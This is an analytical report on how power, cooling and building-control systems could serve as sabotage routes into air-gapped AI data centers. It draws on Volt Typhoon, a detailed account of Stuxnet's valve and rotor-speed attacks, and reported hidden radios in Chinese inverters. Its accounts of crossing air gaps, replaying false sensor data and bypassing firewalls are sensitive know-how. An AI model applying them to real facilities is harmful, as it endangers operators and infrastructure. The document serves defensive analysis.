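# Power, cooling and building management systems as sabotage routes into AI data centers

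## How power, cooling and building controls serve an isolated AI campus

An AI data center is a building full of servers that train and run AI models, and a campus is several such buildings on one site. The servers need a steady supply of electricity and a way to shed the heat it produces. Transformers, batteries and generators supply the power, while pumps and chillers remove the heat. Together with the building's ventilation and fire equipment, these machines make up the facility systems. The computers and controllers that run them are called operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the information technology (IT) in the racks.

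Some proposals for protecting the most valuable AI models would cut the servers off from every outside network, so that a foreign intelligence service could not copy a model over the internet. Such a campus would still buy its transformers, battery cabinets and chillers from outside manufacturers, and outside technicians would service many of them. Sabotage through this equipment would stop, break or slow the servers without stealing anything. How feasible that is depends on how the equipment is connected and who has access to it.

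### From the grid to the rack

A large campus takes high-voltage electricity from the grid, from its own generators such as gas turbines, or from both. Transformers lower the voltage in steps to a level the buildings can use. A transformer is mostly copper, steel and oil, with little in it to hack, but the devices that adjust its voltage under load run software. So do protective relays, which are small computers that measure current and trip a breaker when they detect a fault.

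Power then passes through switchgear, rows of cabinets whose breakers and switches send current to each part of the site and cut off faulty sections. If the grid fails, a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and controls machines, starts the generators and transfers the load to them. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps the servers running while the generators start. In a common design, the UPS converts incoming alternating current to direct current, keeps a bank of batteries charged, and uses an inverter to turn the direct current back into alternating current for the building. When the incoming supply fails, the batteries keep feeding the inverter, so the servers don't lose power.

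*Transforming Future Data Center Operations and Management via Physical AI* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the last part of the power path, which runs from the UPS through power distribution units to the racks and the cooling devices. The cooling therefore depends on the electrical system as much as the servers do, and an upstream fault can shut down both.

### From the chip to the outside air

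Nearly all the power that enters a rack leaves it as heat. Cao and colleagues put the load of one rack of AI processors at up to 50 or 100 kilowatts, the higher figure being about the draw of forty electric kettles. Air cannot easily carry away that much heat, so AI sites increasingly pump liquid to the chips. The liquid carries the heat to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), where a heat exchanger passes it to a separate loop of water. A chiller plant cools that water, and cooling towers or large outdoor radiators release the heat to the air. The same plant supplies the air handlers, which cool whatever the liquid does not reach.

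Most of these systems run on feedback, in which a controller compares a measured temperature with a target and adjusts a pump, fan or valve to close the difference. According to Cao and colleagues, most industrial data centers still work this way, reacting to readings with little ability to predict. The controller depends on its sensor, so if the reading is too low, it will under-cool a hot hall even when it is working correctly. The building management system (BMS) sits above the individual loops and consists of the software and controllers that monitor and coordinate cooling and ventilation as a whole.

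Arrangements differ from site to site, but the usual division of labor looks like this:

| Equipment | What controls it | Who usually maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Substation and transformers | Protective relays, voltage regulators, temperature monitors | The utility on its side of the connection; a high-voltage contractor on the owner's side |
| Switchgear and generators | Relays, PLCs, engine controllers | Electrical contractors and the manufacturers' dealers |
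| UPS and batteries | Firmware inside the unit, often with a network card for status reports | The manufacturer's technicians, under a service contract |
| CDUs | A controller in each unit, with a link to the BMS | The CDU maker or server supplier, helped by site staff |
| Chillers, towers and pumps | Built-in controllers, PLCs and the BMS | The chiller maker and a mechanical contractor |
| BMS | Its own servers and field controllers | The firm that installed it, with site staff |

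No single firm looks after the whole chain, but some firms look after a piece of it almost everywhere. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) describes one service company as a supplier to 80% of the world's data center operators. The same article quotes Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official now at the consultancy FTI, on the cooling, fire-suppression and access-control layer: "People aren't thinking about that." FTI sells security advice, so his claim warrants some caution, but the US Department of the Air Force takes a similar view of its own bases. In an August 2026 memorandum, it put electrical distribution, generator monitoring, UPS, air conditioning and fire suppression under one cybersecurity policy and noted that IT's well-defined security principles are applied unevenly to control systems.

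### What an air gap cuts

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside. On an AI campus, the protected system is the compute network, which consists of the servers, their storage and the links between them. The gap prevents anyone from logging in from outside or sending a stolen model out over a network. Electricity, water, spare parts and people still cross the boundary.

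Facility systems often sit on a separate network, but operators have ordinary reasons to connect it to the outside. Manufacturers monitor UPS units and chillers remotely to spot parts that are about to fail, and a service contract may depend on this monitoring. A utility needs metering data from a customer that draws as much power as a town, and may send it signals to reduce load. A company with several campuses may want to run them all from one control room. Technicians also bring in laptops and replacement boards. An operator can refuse the remote links if it accepts slower repairs and hires more staff, but refusing the visits is much harder because equipment such as chillers has to be repaired on site.

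Facility and compute networks also tend to be connected. Cooling works better when its controllers receive data on server load, and operators like to see temperatures and workloads on one screen. The Department of the Air Force warns that a compromised control system can provide a way into the wider network, as well as directly causing physical damage and mission failure. An operator who isolates the servers but leaves the BMS online may therefore not have a complete air gap.

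Isolating a campus to keep a model secret is meant to protect confidentiality, but for control systems the Air Force memorandum ranks continued availability, correct operation and integrity slightly above the confidentiality of data. A security program designed to prevent theft can therefore do that well and still do little to keep the pumps running. The published standards for isolated AI sites would need to be checked for this gap.

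### Ways in, and what they could do

An attacker could reach facility equipment by three routes, and an air gap affects each of them differently.

One way across the air gap is an implant, a chip or radio added during manufacture without the buyer's knowledge. It enters the site inside the delivered equipment. The attacker needs access to the factory or another point in the supply chain, and the implant must either act on its own or receive a signal at a site with no outside network connection. Both are hard to achieve, but nobody has to break in later.

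An attacker can alter the firmware on genuine hardware, either before delivery or through an update. A single compromise at the manufacturer can reach every customer who installs the update. Digital signatures detect tampering only if it happens after the manufacturer signs the code. At an isolated site, a person has to carry the update in, which slows the attack and gives the operator a chance to inspect the update, but does not prevent the attack. The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant through controllers behind an air gap.

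An attacker who exploits trusted maintenance access doesn't need to tamper with the product. They can steal a vendor's remote credentials, or recruit or deceive a technician whose job is to adjust the equipment. An air gap that covers the facility network prevents the remote attack, but not one carried out through a technician on site.

Ordinary security flaws in equipment that nobody has tampered with can make any of these routes easier to use, and the country of manufacture is a poor guide to which equipment has them. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee that the electric grid would be less secure with Chinese-made components at critical control layers. But he also pointed out that in Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against US telephone companies, the intruders got in through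 flaws in American-made routers.

However an attacker gets in, sabotage could cause an outage, lasting damage or a slow loss of performance. An outage stops the servers until power or cooling returns. Lasting damage means that a transformer, a chiller, the servers themselves or other equipment must be repaired or replaced, and the delay then depends on spare parts. A slow loss of performance is the hardest to notice. Cooling runs slightly short, the chips slow down to stay within temperature limits, and the work takes longer while staff look for an ordinary fault.

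Disruptions to an AI data center vary widely in how much they harm training. Developers save checkpoints, copies of a model's state from which training can resume, so a short outage that damages nothing should set training back only by the time since the last checkpoint plus the time to restart. Cao and colleagues also class model training among the jobs that tolerate some delay. Bloomberg Government reported that even the slightest disruption can have long-term consequences for training, which seems too strong as a general claim. Damage to equipment that takes months to replace, or a slowdown that nobody diagnoses, could set training back much further.

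### Volt Typhoon and access ahead of a conflict

The best public evidence that a state would arrange access like this years before using it concerns Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to China. US agencies first described the group in May 2023. In February 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI, with partners in Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand, published a much fuller account, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024). The US agencies had confirmed intrusions at multiple organizations, mostly in communications, energy, transportation and water, on the mainland and in territories including Guam. The group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The agencies assessed "with high confidence"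 that it was positioning itself on office networks to cross into OT and disrupt it, and they feared it would do so in a crisis or war.

The agencies based that judgment about motive on the intruders' behavior, which did not look to them like ordinary espionage. The intruders typically entered through a flaw in an internet-facing router, firewall or similar device, stole administrators' credentials, studied the network, and did very little else. They returned to the same victims over several years to refresh what they had stolen. In one confirmed case the group had moved into a control system and was in a position to enter another. CISA and its partners listed manipulation of the heating, ventilation and air conditioning in server rooms among the disruptions such access could allow, but described no case of the group doing it.

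Accounts since then differ on whether Volt Typhoon's campaign failed. The 2025 threat assessment by the US intelligence agencies described it as an effort to gain access in advance for attacks during a crisis or conflict, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. In July 2025, Kristina Walter of the NSA said of the group, "The good news is, they really failed," in remarks carried by The Record. But *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, also in The Record, reported that Dragos, a firm that investigates intrusions into industrial systems, found the group kept attacking US utilities through 2025. Some of the breaches may never be discovered, according to the article.

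In March 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, told senators that China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups would keep trying to compromise critical infrastructure, partly to "create options for future disruption". The statement did not name Volt Typhoon, and BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* criticized the full assessment for also leaving it out. A month after the statement, CISA and agencies in Britain, Germany, Japan and elsewhere warned about covert networks of hijacked home and office devices. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) reported that the agencies listed Volt Typhoon among the networks' users.

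Zetter (2026) complained in *Silent Train* that officials had published little detail to support their descriptions of Volt Typhoon's skill. Much of that detail came in October 2026 from the telecommunications company Lumen. *Silent Train* (2026), by Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, describes three years of tracking the chains of hijacked routers and other devices through which Volt Typhoon reached its targets. The group used each chain against one target and then discarded it. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, told Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, that the group could build a new chain in under two minutes. The laboratory notified hundreds of victims, including energy and water organizations. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the operation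 also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

Horka's findings slightly weaken the agencies' 2024 case for preparation, which relied on the apparent lack of data theft. Horka told Zetter that the group had taken documents on military operations and that its purpose was a combination of espionage and preparation. The case still holds, because the same access can serve both purposes and the victims cluster in Hawaii, California and Texas, states with a large part in US military operations in the Pacific.

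Volt Typhoon usually gets in through a device that faces the internet, and a campus that put its facility systems behind the air gap along with its servers would not offer one. The utility outside the fence would still be exposed, and so would the maintenance firms. Lumen's Black Lotus Labs found the group targeting managed service providers, which run other organizations' IT for them, and the software that administers many machines at once. The case is strong evidence of intent and patience, but it provides almost no evidence about implants because the published accounts describe intrusion over networks, not hardware added at a factory.

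Nobody has publicly confirmed state access of this kind in the facility systems of an AI campus. CISA and its partners named no such site in 2024, and Black Lotus Labs did not include AI campuses among the sectors it listed in 2026. This is weak evidence that no such access exists, because the group erases its traces, and Horka cautioned Kapko against treating the findings as a complete count. The disclosure duties that Bloomberg Government listed for data centers come from state breach-notification laws and federal rules such as those of the Securities and Exchange Commission. These mostly concern exposed personal data or harm to investors, so an operator might not have to disclose a dormant foothold in a chiller controller. CISA had planned to study how data center failures could spread to other sectors, but that work stopped during the partial government shutdown of early 2026.

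## Stuxnet: damage through controllers inside an air-gapped plant

Stuxnet, malware that came to light in 2010, very probably broke machines, which Volt Typhoon is not publicly known to have done. Its target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, which had no connection to the internet. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) gives the usual account of its origin, in which the United States and Israel developed it over several years as an alternative to bombing the plant. That account rests heavily on journalists' interviews with US officials. *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay, 2013) calls it the first computer network attack known to have caused physical damage across a border.

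Both versions of Stuxnet were designed to break the rotors of the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium at Natanz. These centrifuges are tall cylinders whose rotors spin about a thousand times a second. Iran's model, the IR-1, is based on a European design from around 1970, and Iran never got it to run reliably. Pipes connect the centrifuges into cascades of 164, and the uranium gas becomes slightly more enriched at each stage. The gas has to stay at near-vacuum pressure because higher pressure strains the rotors.

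### Carried in by contractors

*W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis for the security company Symantec (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), describes the malware's aim as reprogramming PLCs and hiding the changes from the equipment's operators. Engineers program a PLC from an ordinary Windows laptop running the manufacturer's software. Many controllers have no network connection, so the engineer plugs the laptop in directly. Ralph Langner, a German control-system specialist who also analyzed the malware, sees this practice as the way across the air gap. According to his *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the attackers infected the laptops and USB sticks of contractors who worked at Natanz, and the contractors unknowingly carried the malware past the guards.

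The early version spread only through infected project files for Siemens controllers. Opening one in the Siemens software infected the computer. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a later Symantec report by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, found that this version was in circulation by November 2007 and in development as early as November 2005. Somebody submitted a sample to a public virus-checking service in 2007, but the antivirus industry took another six years to recognize it.

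The version that followed in 2009 could copy itself over local networks and on USB sticks, using stolen digital certificates and Windows flaws then unknown to Microsoft. Langner suspects that the attackers had lost their direct route to the right laptops, or that the equipment they now wanted to reach was held by contractors they could not infect. Stuxnet recorded each machine it infected, which let Symantec trace 12,000 infections to five organizations in Iran between June 2009 and May 2010, as McCaney (2011) reported in *Symatec Report Shows Stuxnet Worm Targeted 5 Iranian Facilites*. Contractors also took it to their other clients, and it reached roughly 100,000 computers worldwide. A little-known Belarusian antivirus company noticed it in 2010.

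Infected computers with an internet connection reported back to the attackers, but the air gap kept the attackers from sending commands to the controllers inside the plant. They had to write every decision into the code beforehand, and Langner points out that they could not call the attack off once it was on the controllers.

Stuxnet therefore had to recognize Natanz by itself. The later version attacked only where it found enough frequency converters, the devices that set a motor's speed, from two manufacturers, one Iranian and one Finnish. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, matched a motor frequency in the code, 1,064 hertz, to the figure a government official had given their institute for the IR-1 centrifuge in 2008. Neither they nor the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited the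 plant regularly, could confirm that Natanz used converters from those two companies. If Natanz was the target, the attackers knew more about its control equipment than the inspectors did.

### The attack on the valves

IR-1 centrifuges broke so often that Iran had built a protection system to keep a cascade running when some of them failed. Valves cut off any centrifuge that began to vibrate. When too many centrifuges in one stage were cut off, the pressure there rose, and an exhaust valve opened to relieve it. The early version of Stuxnet attacked the controllers that ran this system.

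During an attack, the malware closed valves at both ends of a cascade while gas kept flowing in, so the pressure in the remaining centrifuges rose. The exhaust valves should then have opened. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the malware falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the small controllers that operated those valves read a dangerous pressure as normal. Meanwhile, the plant's control program kept running, cut off from the machinery. The malware had recorded 21 seconds of ordinary sensor readings and played them in a loop to that program and the control room screens. The Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011) notes that Symantec's analysis also found the faked readings, so two separate teams support this finding.

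The attackers could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges per controller by letting the pressure rise until the gas turned solid. Instead the malware monitored the centrifuges and stopped well short of that. Langner concludes that the aim was to wear the rotors out early, so that the failures would look like Iran's usual centrifuge problems. The malware also attacked only six of the 18 cascades in a module. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) found no clear reason for that number, but observed that attacking six could have damaged many machines without making the operator suspicious.

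Nobody outside the operation knows how many rotors this version broke, if any. It depended so closely on the plant's layout that a small change could defeat it, and Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades.

### The attack on rotor speed

The 2009 version attacked the drive system instead of the valves. The drive system ran on different, smaller controllers. The code commanded the rotors to spin about a third faster than normal for fifteen minutes. About a month later, it commanded them to slow almost to a stop and then return to speed, over fifty minutes. Spinning too fast strains the rotor wall, while slowing down and speeding up takes the rotor through speeds at which it vibrates and may break.

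Albright and colleagues found that the top speed in the code was very close to the maximum the aluminum rotor could withstand. They doubted that the centrifuges always reached that speed, since fifteen minutes might be too short. In the slow phase, the speed might also have dropped by less than a fifth before the phase ended. The code therefore does not show how many centrifuges a single attack would have broken.

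Concealment was much cruder than in the valve attack. The malware suspended the legitimate control program, so any speed readings taken from the controller would have stayed at their last normal value. They would have looked right because rotor speed barely changes in ordinary operation. Albright and colleagues add that the malware switched off the converters' own warnings. In many accounts, including Aanonsen's, operators watched recorded data while the rotors sped up, but Langner found this replay only in the valve attack. He thinks staff in the cascade hall could have heard the rotors slowing down if they had taken off their ear protection.

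### What the inspectors counted

The main evidence of damage comes from the IAEA's quarterly reports, which gave the number of cascades in each part of the plant and whether they were enriching. Albright and his colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that follows nuclear programs, reviewed these reports in December 2010. The problems were concentrated in one module of 18 cascades. Twelve of them were enriching uranium in June 2009, but only ten by August and six by November. The others were under vacuum but contained no uranium. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 cascades, which held 1,804 centrifuges.

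Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, or 11 to 12 percent of the peak of 8,692 installed. Officials close to the IAEA had told them that up to a tenth of the centrifuges might fail in a normal year. Losing 1,000 within a few months is far above that rate, although some may have broken as early as the summer and gone unrepaired.

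The figure of 1,000 destroyed centrifuges is inferred from machines that were removed and replaced. A bad batch of components could have had the same effect, but Albright and colleagues found it hard to explain why a bad batch would have run for so long before failing. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges", although another Iranian official said that staff had caught the virus before it did harm. By October 2011 the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) stated without qualification that the malware had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Langner remained more careful because no information exists on how many controllers Stuxnet infected. The timing, the code and Ahmadinejad's admission make Stuxnet the most likely cause, but the number could be off by hundreds.

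### The dispute over delay

Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, even though the damage to a tenth of its centrifuges appeared in those months, and it held steady afterwards. Iran had replacements available. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), a summary of press reporting on the IAEA's files, describes hundreds of new machines arriving to replace the broken ones.

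In a February 2011 update quoted by the Iran Times, Albright's institute nevertheless judged that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program at Natanz during 2010 and helped slow its expansion, though it had not delayed the buildup of enriched uranium. The institute also argued that losing 1,000 centrifuges might matter more than it appeared, because Iran perhaps had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 in all. Iran had already installed 9,000 and lost an estimated 1,000 in routine operation, so losing another 1,000 would have left it enough materials for only 1,000 to 4,000 more.

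Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London disputed nearly all of this. Her paper *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) argues that the evidence of any impact is circumstantial and inconclusive, and that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed. She also argued that the attack may have helped Iran. According to press accounts in Datamation's *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities*, she reasoned that Stuxnet exposed weaknesses Iran would otherwise have missed and that production rose in the year after its discovery. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) adds that the number of centrifuges grew.

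Her doubts about the evidence are fair, but the growth figures don't rule out a delay. Natanz was expanding before the attack, so it could have had more centrifuges in 2011 than in 2009 even if Stuxnet slowed the expansion. The argument that Iran gained overall also assumes Iran would not have fixed its weaknesses without Stuxnet, which nobody can check.

Lindsay's view is closer to Albright's than the quarrel suggests. The Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why* quotes him as finding "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself", at best. The same article reports that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Langner's estimate of a two-year setback is the outlier. He shows no calculation for it, and it is hard to reconcile with steady output. The inspectors' figures fit better with a loss of several months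 of expansion and little or no loss of product, since six cascades in the damaged module were still out of use in August 2010.

Langner and Lindsay agree that the attackers held back, so the actual damage does not show how much harm they could have done. Langner argues that they chose to hold back because destroying every running centrifuge at once would have gained them no more than slow attrition. Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running in the summer of 2010 and another 5,000 in stock, and slow attrition also made its engineers doubt their own competence. Lindsay attributes the restraint to fear of discovery. In his half of *A Cyber Disagreement*, a published exchange with Kello, he wrote that attackers who rely on secrecy have to limit their ambitions.

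If Lindsay is right, the restraint would disappear once secrecy stopped mattering, for example in the opening days of a war. Jason Healey, a scholar whom Aanonsen quotes, similarly says that cyber operations in general have stayed mild "because states haven't been willing to play for higher stakes." The modest damage at Natanz is therefore weak evidence that an attack timed for a conflict would be mild. Natanz could also keep enriching when one cascade failed, whereas a training run spread across a whole campus may not be able to continue if part of the campus fails.

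### What a standardized campus would make easier

Langner thought that Stuxnet needed a state's support to gather intelligence, get inside and, most of all, test the attack. Not all three tasks would be easier if the target were an AI campus.

Intelligence on Natanz was hard to get because much of the plant was homemade. The Iranians had improvised its protection system, and whoever planned the valve attack knew that system in great detail. Power plants and substations, in Langner's view, use standard products from a handful of vendors, often in similar or identical configurations, so an engineer who understands one plant can use most of that knowledge in the next. An AI campus is more like these sites than like Natanz. Its chillers, UPS units and building controllers are mostly catalog products, and a company building quickly has good reason to repeat the same hall many times. An attacker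 could learn a lot from manuals or by hiring people who have worked on the equipment.

Manuals would not cover how a particular site has set up its controllers and alarms, or how its staff respond when a unit goes offline. An attacker would need to know all of that to cause a slow, hidden loss of cooling, but might need much less of it to cause an outage.

An attack on data center equipment would also be cheaper to test than Stuxnet was. Langner argues that Stuxnet's makers must have tried it on a working IR-1 cascade with real uranium gas in it, because an empty centrifuge behaves differently. Schneier's *More Stuxnet News* relays a New York Times report that Israel tested it at its Dimona nuclear site on centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's. A state could buy a chiller or a UPS to rehearse on, but not a full campus under load, where hundreds of units react to each other and to the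 servers. It would learn little from testing one machine about whether the rest would make up for its loss.

Standardization helps an attacker least with access, since Natanz depended on visiting contractors just as an AI campus does. It still helps somewhat, because one maker's technicians visit many data centers, which gives an attacker more chances to infect a laptop that will eventually reach the target. An operator can counter this by keeping its own programming laptops on site and forbidding all others. That would have blocked one of the early Stuxnet's routes, though an infected project file on a USB stick would still have worked if nobody inspected it.

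Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding it. An attacker who doesn't mind the victim knowing can save most of that. Langner did not expect a sophisticated peacetime attack on a single high-value American target. He thought copycats would prefer to hit many ordinary installations at once, because the same code would work on all of them. A large AI campus doesn't fit neatly into either category, since it is a single high-value target built from ordinary parts.

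Lindsay draws the opposite lesson from the same facts. He cites years of reconnaissance and a reported $300 million that the Bush administration authorized for covert projects against Iran's nuclear program, in addition to the resources American and Israeli agencies already had. That sum covered more than Stuxnet, but the operation was clearly slow and expensive, even though Iran had kept default passwords and left publicly known flaws unpatched. In Lindsay's view, such complexity makes attack harder and defense more feasible than people assume. A campus that took the inexpensive precautions Iran neglected would be a harder target in that respect.

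His case relies on how few such attacks were known when he wrote, and the public record has since grown. In April 2026 SecurityWeek reported that the research group SentinelLabs had found fast16, sabotage malware from 2005 that altered the results of engineering calculations. In *Fast16 Malware*, Schneier (2026) judges it "almost certainly state-sponsored" and probably American, and says it was used against Iran. Fast16 attacked computation directly, so it is a precedent for sabotaging servers rather than the equipment around them. Still, it suggests that states had been developing this kind of sabotage for longer than the public record showed in 2013.

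### Protections Natanz had, and those it lacked

Natanz had spare centrifuges and valves that isolated broken ones, which were a large part of why production held up. This redundancy also helped hide the attack, because operators were used to seeing failed centrifuges on their screens and did not treat a few more as an alarm. Backup chillers and pumps would likewise help a data center keep running when single units fail, but they help much less if they run the same compromised firmware as the units they replace.

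The protection system had a serious weakness because it ran on programmable controllers, which the valve attack took over. A hardwired trip avoids this problem because it is a switch that stops a machine through a circuit with no software when temperature, pressure or speed passes a limit. In Langner's reconstruction, relief of excess pressure at Natanz depended on programmable devices at every level. Albright and colleagues were less sure about the speed attack. Safety systems outside the infected controllers may have emptied the gas from failing centrifuges and saved some of them, and Symantec found no code that would have stopped those systems from doing so.

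Industrial chillers, pumps and generators commonly have some hardwired cutouts. These protect the machine by stopping it, so an attack that trips them still causes an outage. A separate safety controller that runs software is less dependable because attackers may reach it too, as they did in the later Triton attack.

A House subcommittee held a hearing in July 2025 to mark fifteen years since Stuxnet's discovery. Energy Central's *What are the unlearned lessons from Stuxnet* (2025) criticized witnesses and members for concentrating on network security, when altered control logic and false sensor signals had caused the damage. The criticism applies especially to an isolated campus, because isolation is a network defense. A pressure gauge connected only to its own dial would have been more useful at Natanz than another firewall.

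The centrifuges had no independent protection, because their vibration sensors reported to the same controllers that the valve attack took over. A server processor, by contrast, measures its own temperature and slows down or switches off when it gets too hot, whatever the building's controllers report. A BMS fed false readings is therefore more likely to stop the servers than to damage them with heat.

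Losing power is also less dangerous for servers than for centrifuges. A centrifuge that slows down with gas inside can become unbalanced and crash, while a server mostly loses some recent work. When an explosion blacked out Natanz years after Stuxnet, the saboteurs probably meant to ruin the centrifuges permanently, as Zetter reported in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. The parts of an AI campus most like a centrifuge hall are the chillers, pumps and generators, which can wreck themselves if their controllers run them incorrectly and no hardwired trip shuts them down.

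Before Stuxnet, according to Langner, saboteurs had supplied Iran's program with manipulated mechanical and electrical equipment. Albright and colleagues mention one reported case at the Natanz pilot plant, where a foreign intelligence service sabotaged frequency converters from Turkey and did limited damage. Frequency converters are digitally controlled power electronics, as are the inverters in UPSs and solar farms.

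## The communication devices reported in Chinese-made solar inverters

In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found unexplained communication devices inside some Chinese-made inverters and batteries. If someone planted them deliberately, they would be a rare public example of an implant in the kind of power equipment a data center buys. They would have arrived inside the product, unlike Stuxnet, which traveled on contractors' laptops and USB sticks.

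The story, which TechCentral carried on May 14, relied on two people who stayed anonymous because they were not authorized to speak to the press. They said that US experts who take apart grid equipment to look for security problems had found communication devices not listed in the product documents inside some solar inverters. One of the two said such devices, including cellular radios, had also been found in some batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. The battery claim matters more for data centers, but only that one person made it.

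Reuters could not learn how many inverters and batteries the experts had opened. The two people would not say how many devices they knew of or who had made the equipment. Without those numbers, nobody can tell whether the radios were rare or common. Reuters also did not report what the devices were wired to, or whether anyone had seen one transmit.

The US government had not publicly acknowledged the finds, but a Department of Energy spokesman told Reuters on the record that manufacturers often fail to disclose and document what their products can do, and that "this functionality may not have malicious intent". He came close to conceding that the department had seen undisclosed functions of some kind, but did not confirm that cellular radios had been found.

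### How a hidden radio gets past a firewall

Inverters usually have a documented remote connection that lets the manufacturer update them and diagnose faults. According to Reuters, utilities typically put a firewall on that connection to keep the equipment from communicating directly with China. A firewall can inspect or block only the traffic that passes through it. A cellular radio inside the inverter would bypass it by sending messages over a phone company's network, and the site's own logs would not record them.

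The radio would also need a connection to the electronics that control the power. If it were wired to the inverter's main processor, someone far away might be able to shut the unit down, change its settings or load altered firmware. A radio attached only to a temperature sensor could only send readings. The missing detail about wiring is therefore needed to judge what the radio could do.

A working link of this sort would let an attacker send commands to equipment already inside the site, which Stuxnet's developers could not do. An attacker with a radio inside the equipment could wait for years and then choose the day to use it, which would suit the kind of wartime disruption that US agencies fear from Volt Typhoon.

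Most of the alarm in 2025 was about the grid. A grid must constantly balance supply and demand, so switching off enough inverters at once could bring down parts of it. pv magazine's *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025) cites a study by the consultancy DNV, which found that an attacker who controlled 3 gigawatts of generation could cause significant trouble in Europe. A European manufacturers' association estimates that Chinese-made inverters connect over 200 gigawatts of solar power there, so 1.5 percent of that capacity would be enough. An attacker targeting one AI campus would need a device on the premises or on the lines that feed it, rather than control of thousands of solar farms.

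### The case that the devices were deliberate

Customers pay for remote monitoring, so a manufacturer that fits a cellular radio for that purpose has good reason to advertise it. A radio missing from the documents needs some other explanation. The reported radios are also suspicious because they would get around the precaution Western utilities had taken, which was to block the documented link. A Chinese manufacturer could reach an ordinary customer's inverter through that link, and would need a second, hidden one only where the buyer had blocked the first.

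Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies, according to experts Reuters consulted, so a manufacturer might not be free to refuse. Mike Rogers, a former director of the NSA, told Reuters that China sees value in putting some American infrastructure "at risk of destruction or disruption". Volt Typhoon's intrusions support that claim. But Rogers was describing Chinese strategy, and Reuters did not report that he had seen the devices or knew their purpose.

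### The case for an innocent explanation

In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more details and credible named sources.

Several of his readers offered harmless explanations. One pointed out that manufacturers save money by using the same chip in many products, and such chips often include a radio. A company might also sell one circuit board in many countries, offer the cellular service in only some of them, and leave the radio out of the manual everywhere else. A reader of pv magazine suggested that companies sometimes build in hardware for communication standards that the industry has not yet agreed on. None of these people had examined the devices, but their explanations fit how electronics companies work and the Energy Department's complaint about poor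 documentation.

Another of Schneier's readers noted that a cellular radio in the United States has to use an American phone network, so the phone company could see it connecting, even if it could not see who was at the other end. Investigators who found such a radio could therefore have checked with the phone company whether it had ever been used. No evidence of use has been made public.

If several suppliers were involved, as claimed, the Chinese state could have instructed them, or they could all have bought the same communication module from one vendor. Buying a shared module would be ordinary business unless someone had tampered with it.

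Some of those who publicized the warning stood to gain from it. In PV Tech's *'Rogue' devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* (2025), the head of the US solar trade association called the matter serious and also argued for keeping tax credits for American factories. The European association that supplied the 200-gigawatt estimate represents competitors of the Chinese companies. These groups had little reason to question the story, though it may still be true.

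The Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of "distorting and smearing China's infrastructure achievements" but, in the words Reuters quoted, neither admitted nor denied that the devices existed. Huawei, the largest inverter maker, declined to comment. It had left the US inverter market in 2019, so it was not an obvious suspect. Six Chinese battery companies that a pending Senate bill would bar from selling to the Department of Homeland Security did not respond.

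The experts probably did find undocumented parts. Two people who apparently knew about the work said so, and the Energy Department responded as though the parts existed. On the public evidence, careless documentation is at least as likely an explanation as sabotage.

### What officials have confirmed since

The public evidence had barely improved by December 2026. In a June 2026 Reuters article, Alper and McFarlane repeated the 2025 finding in one sentence and added nothing to it. No agency is publicly known to have named a model, published a teardown or said what happened to the equipment the experts opened.

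Later accounts have nonetheless been more confident. Just Security's *Securing Solar* says the experts found the devices in equipment "installed throughout the United States", although Reuters gave no count or locations. *Trump Administration Delivers on RSC's Call to Ban Chinese Power Inverters*, released in July 2026 by the Republican Study Committee, a group of House Republicans, goes further. It describes hidden devices that could give adversaries access to large parts of the American grid, and says national security officials had confirmed the members' concerns.

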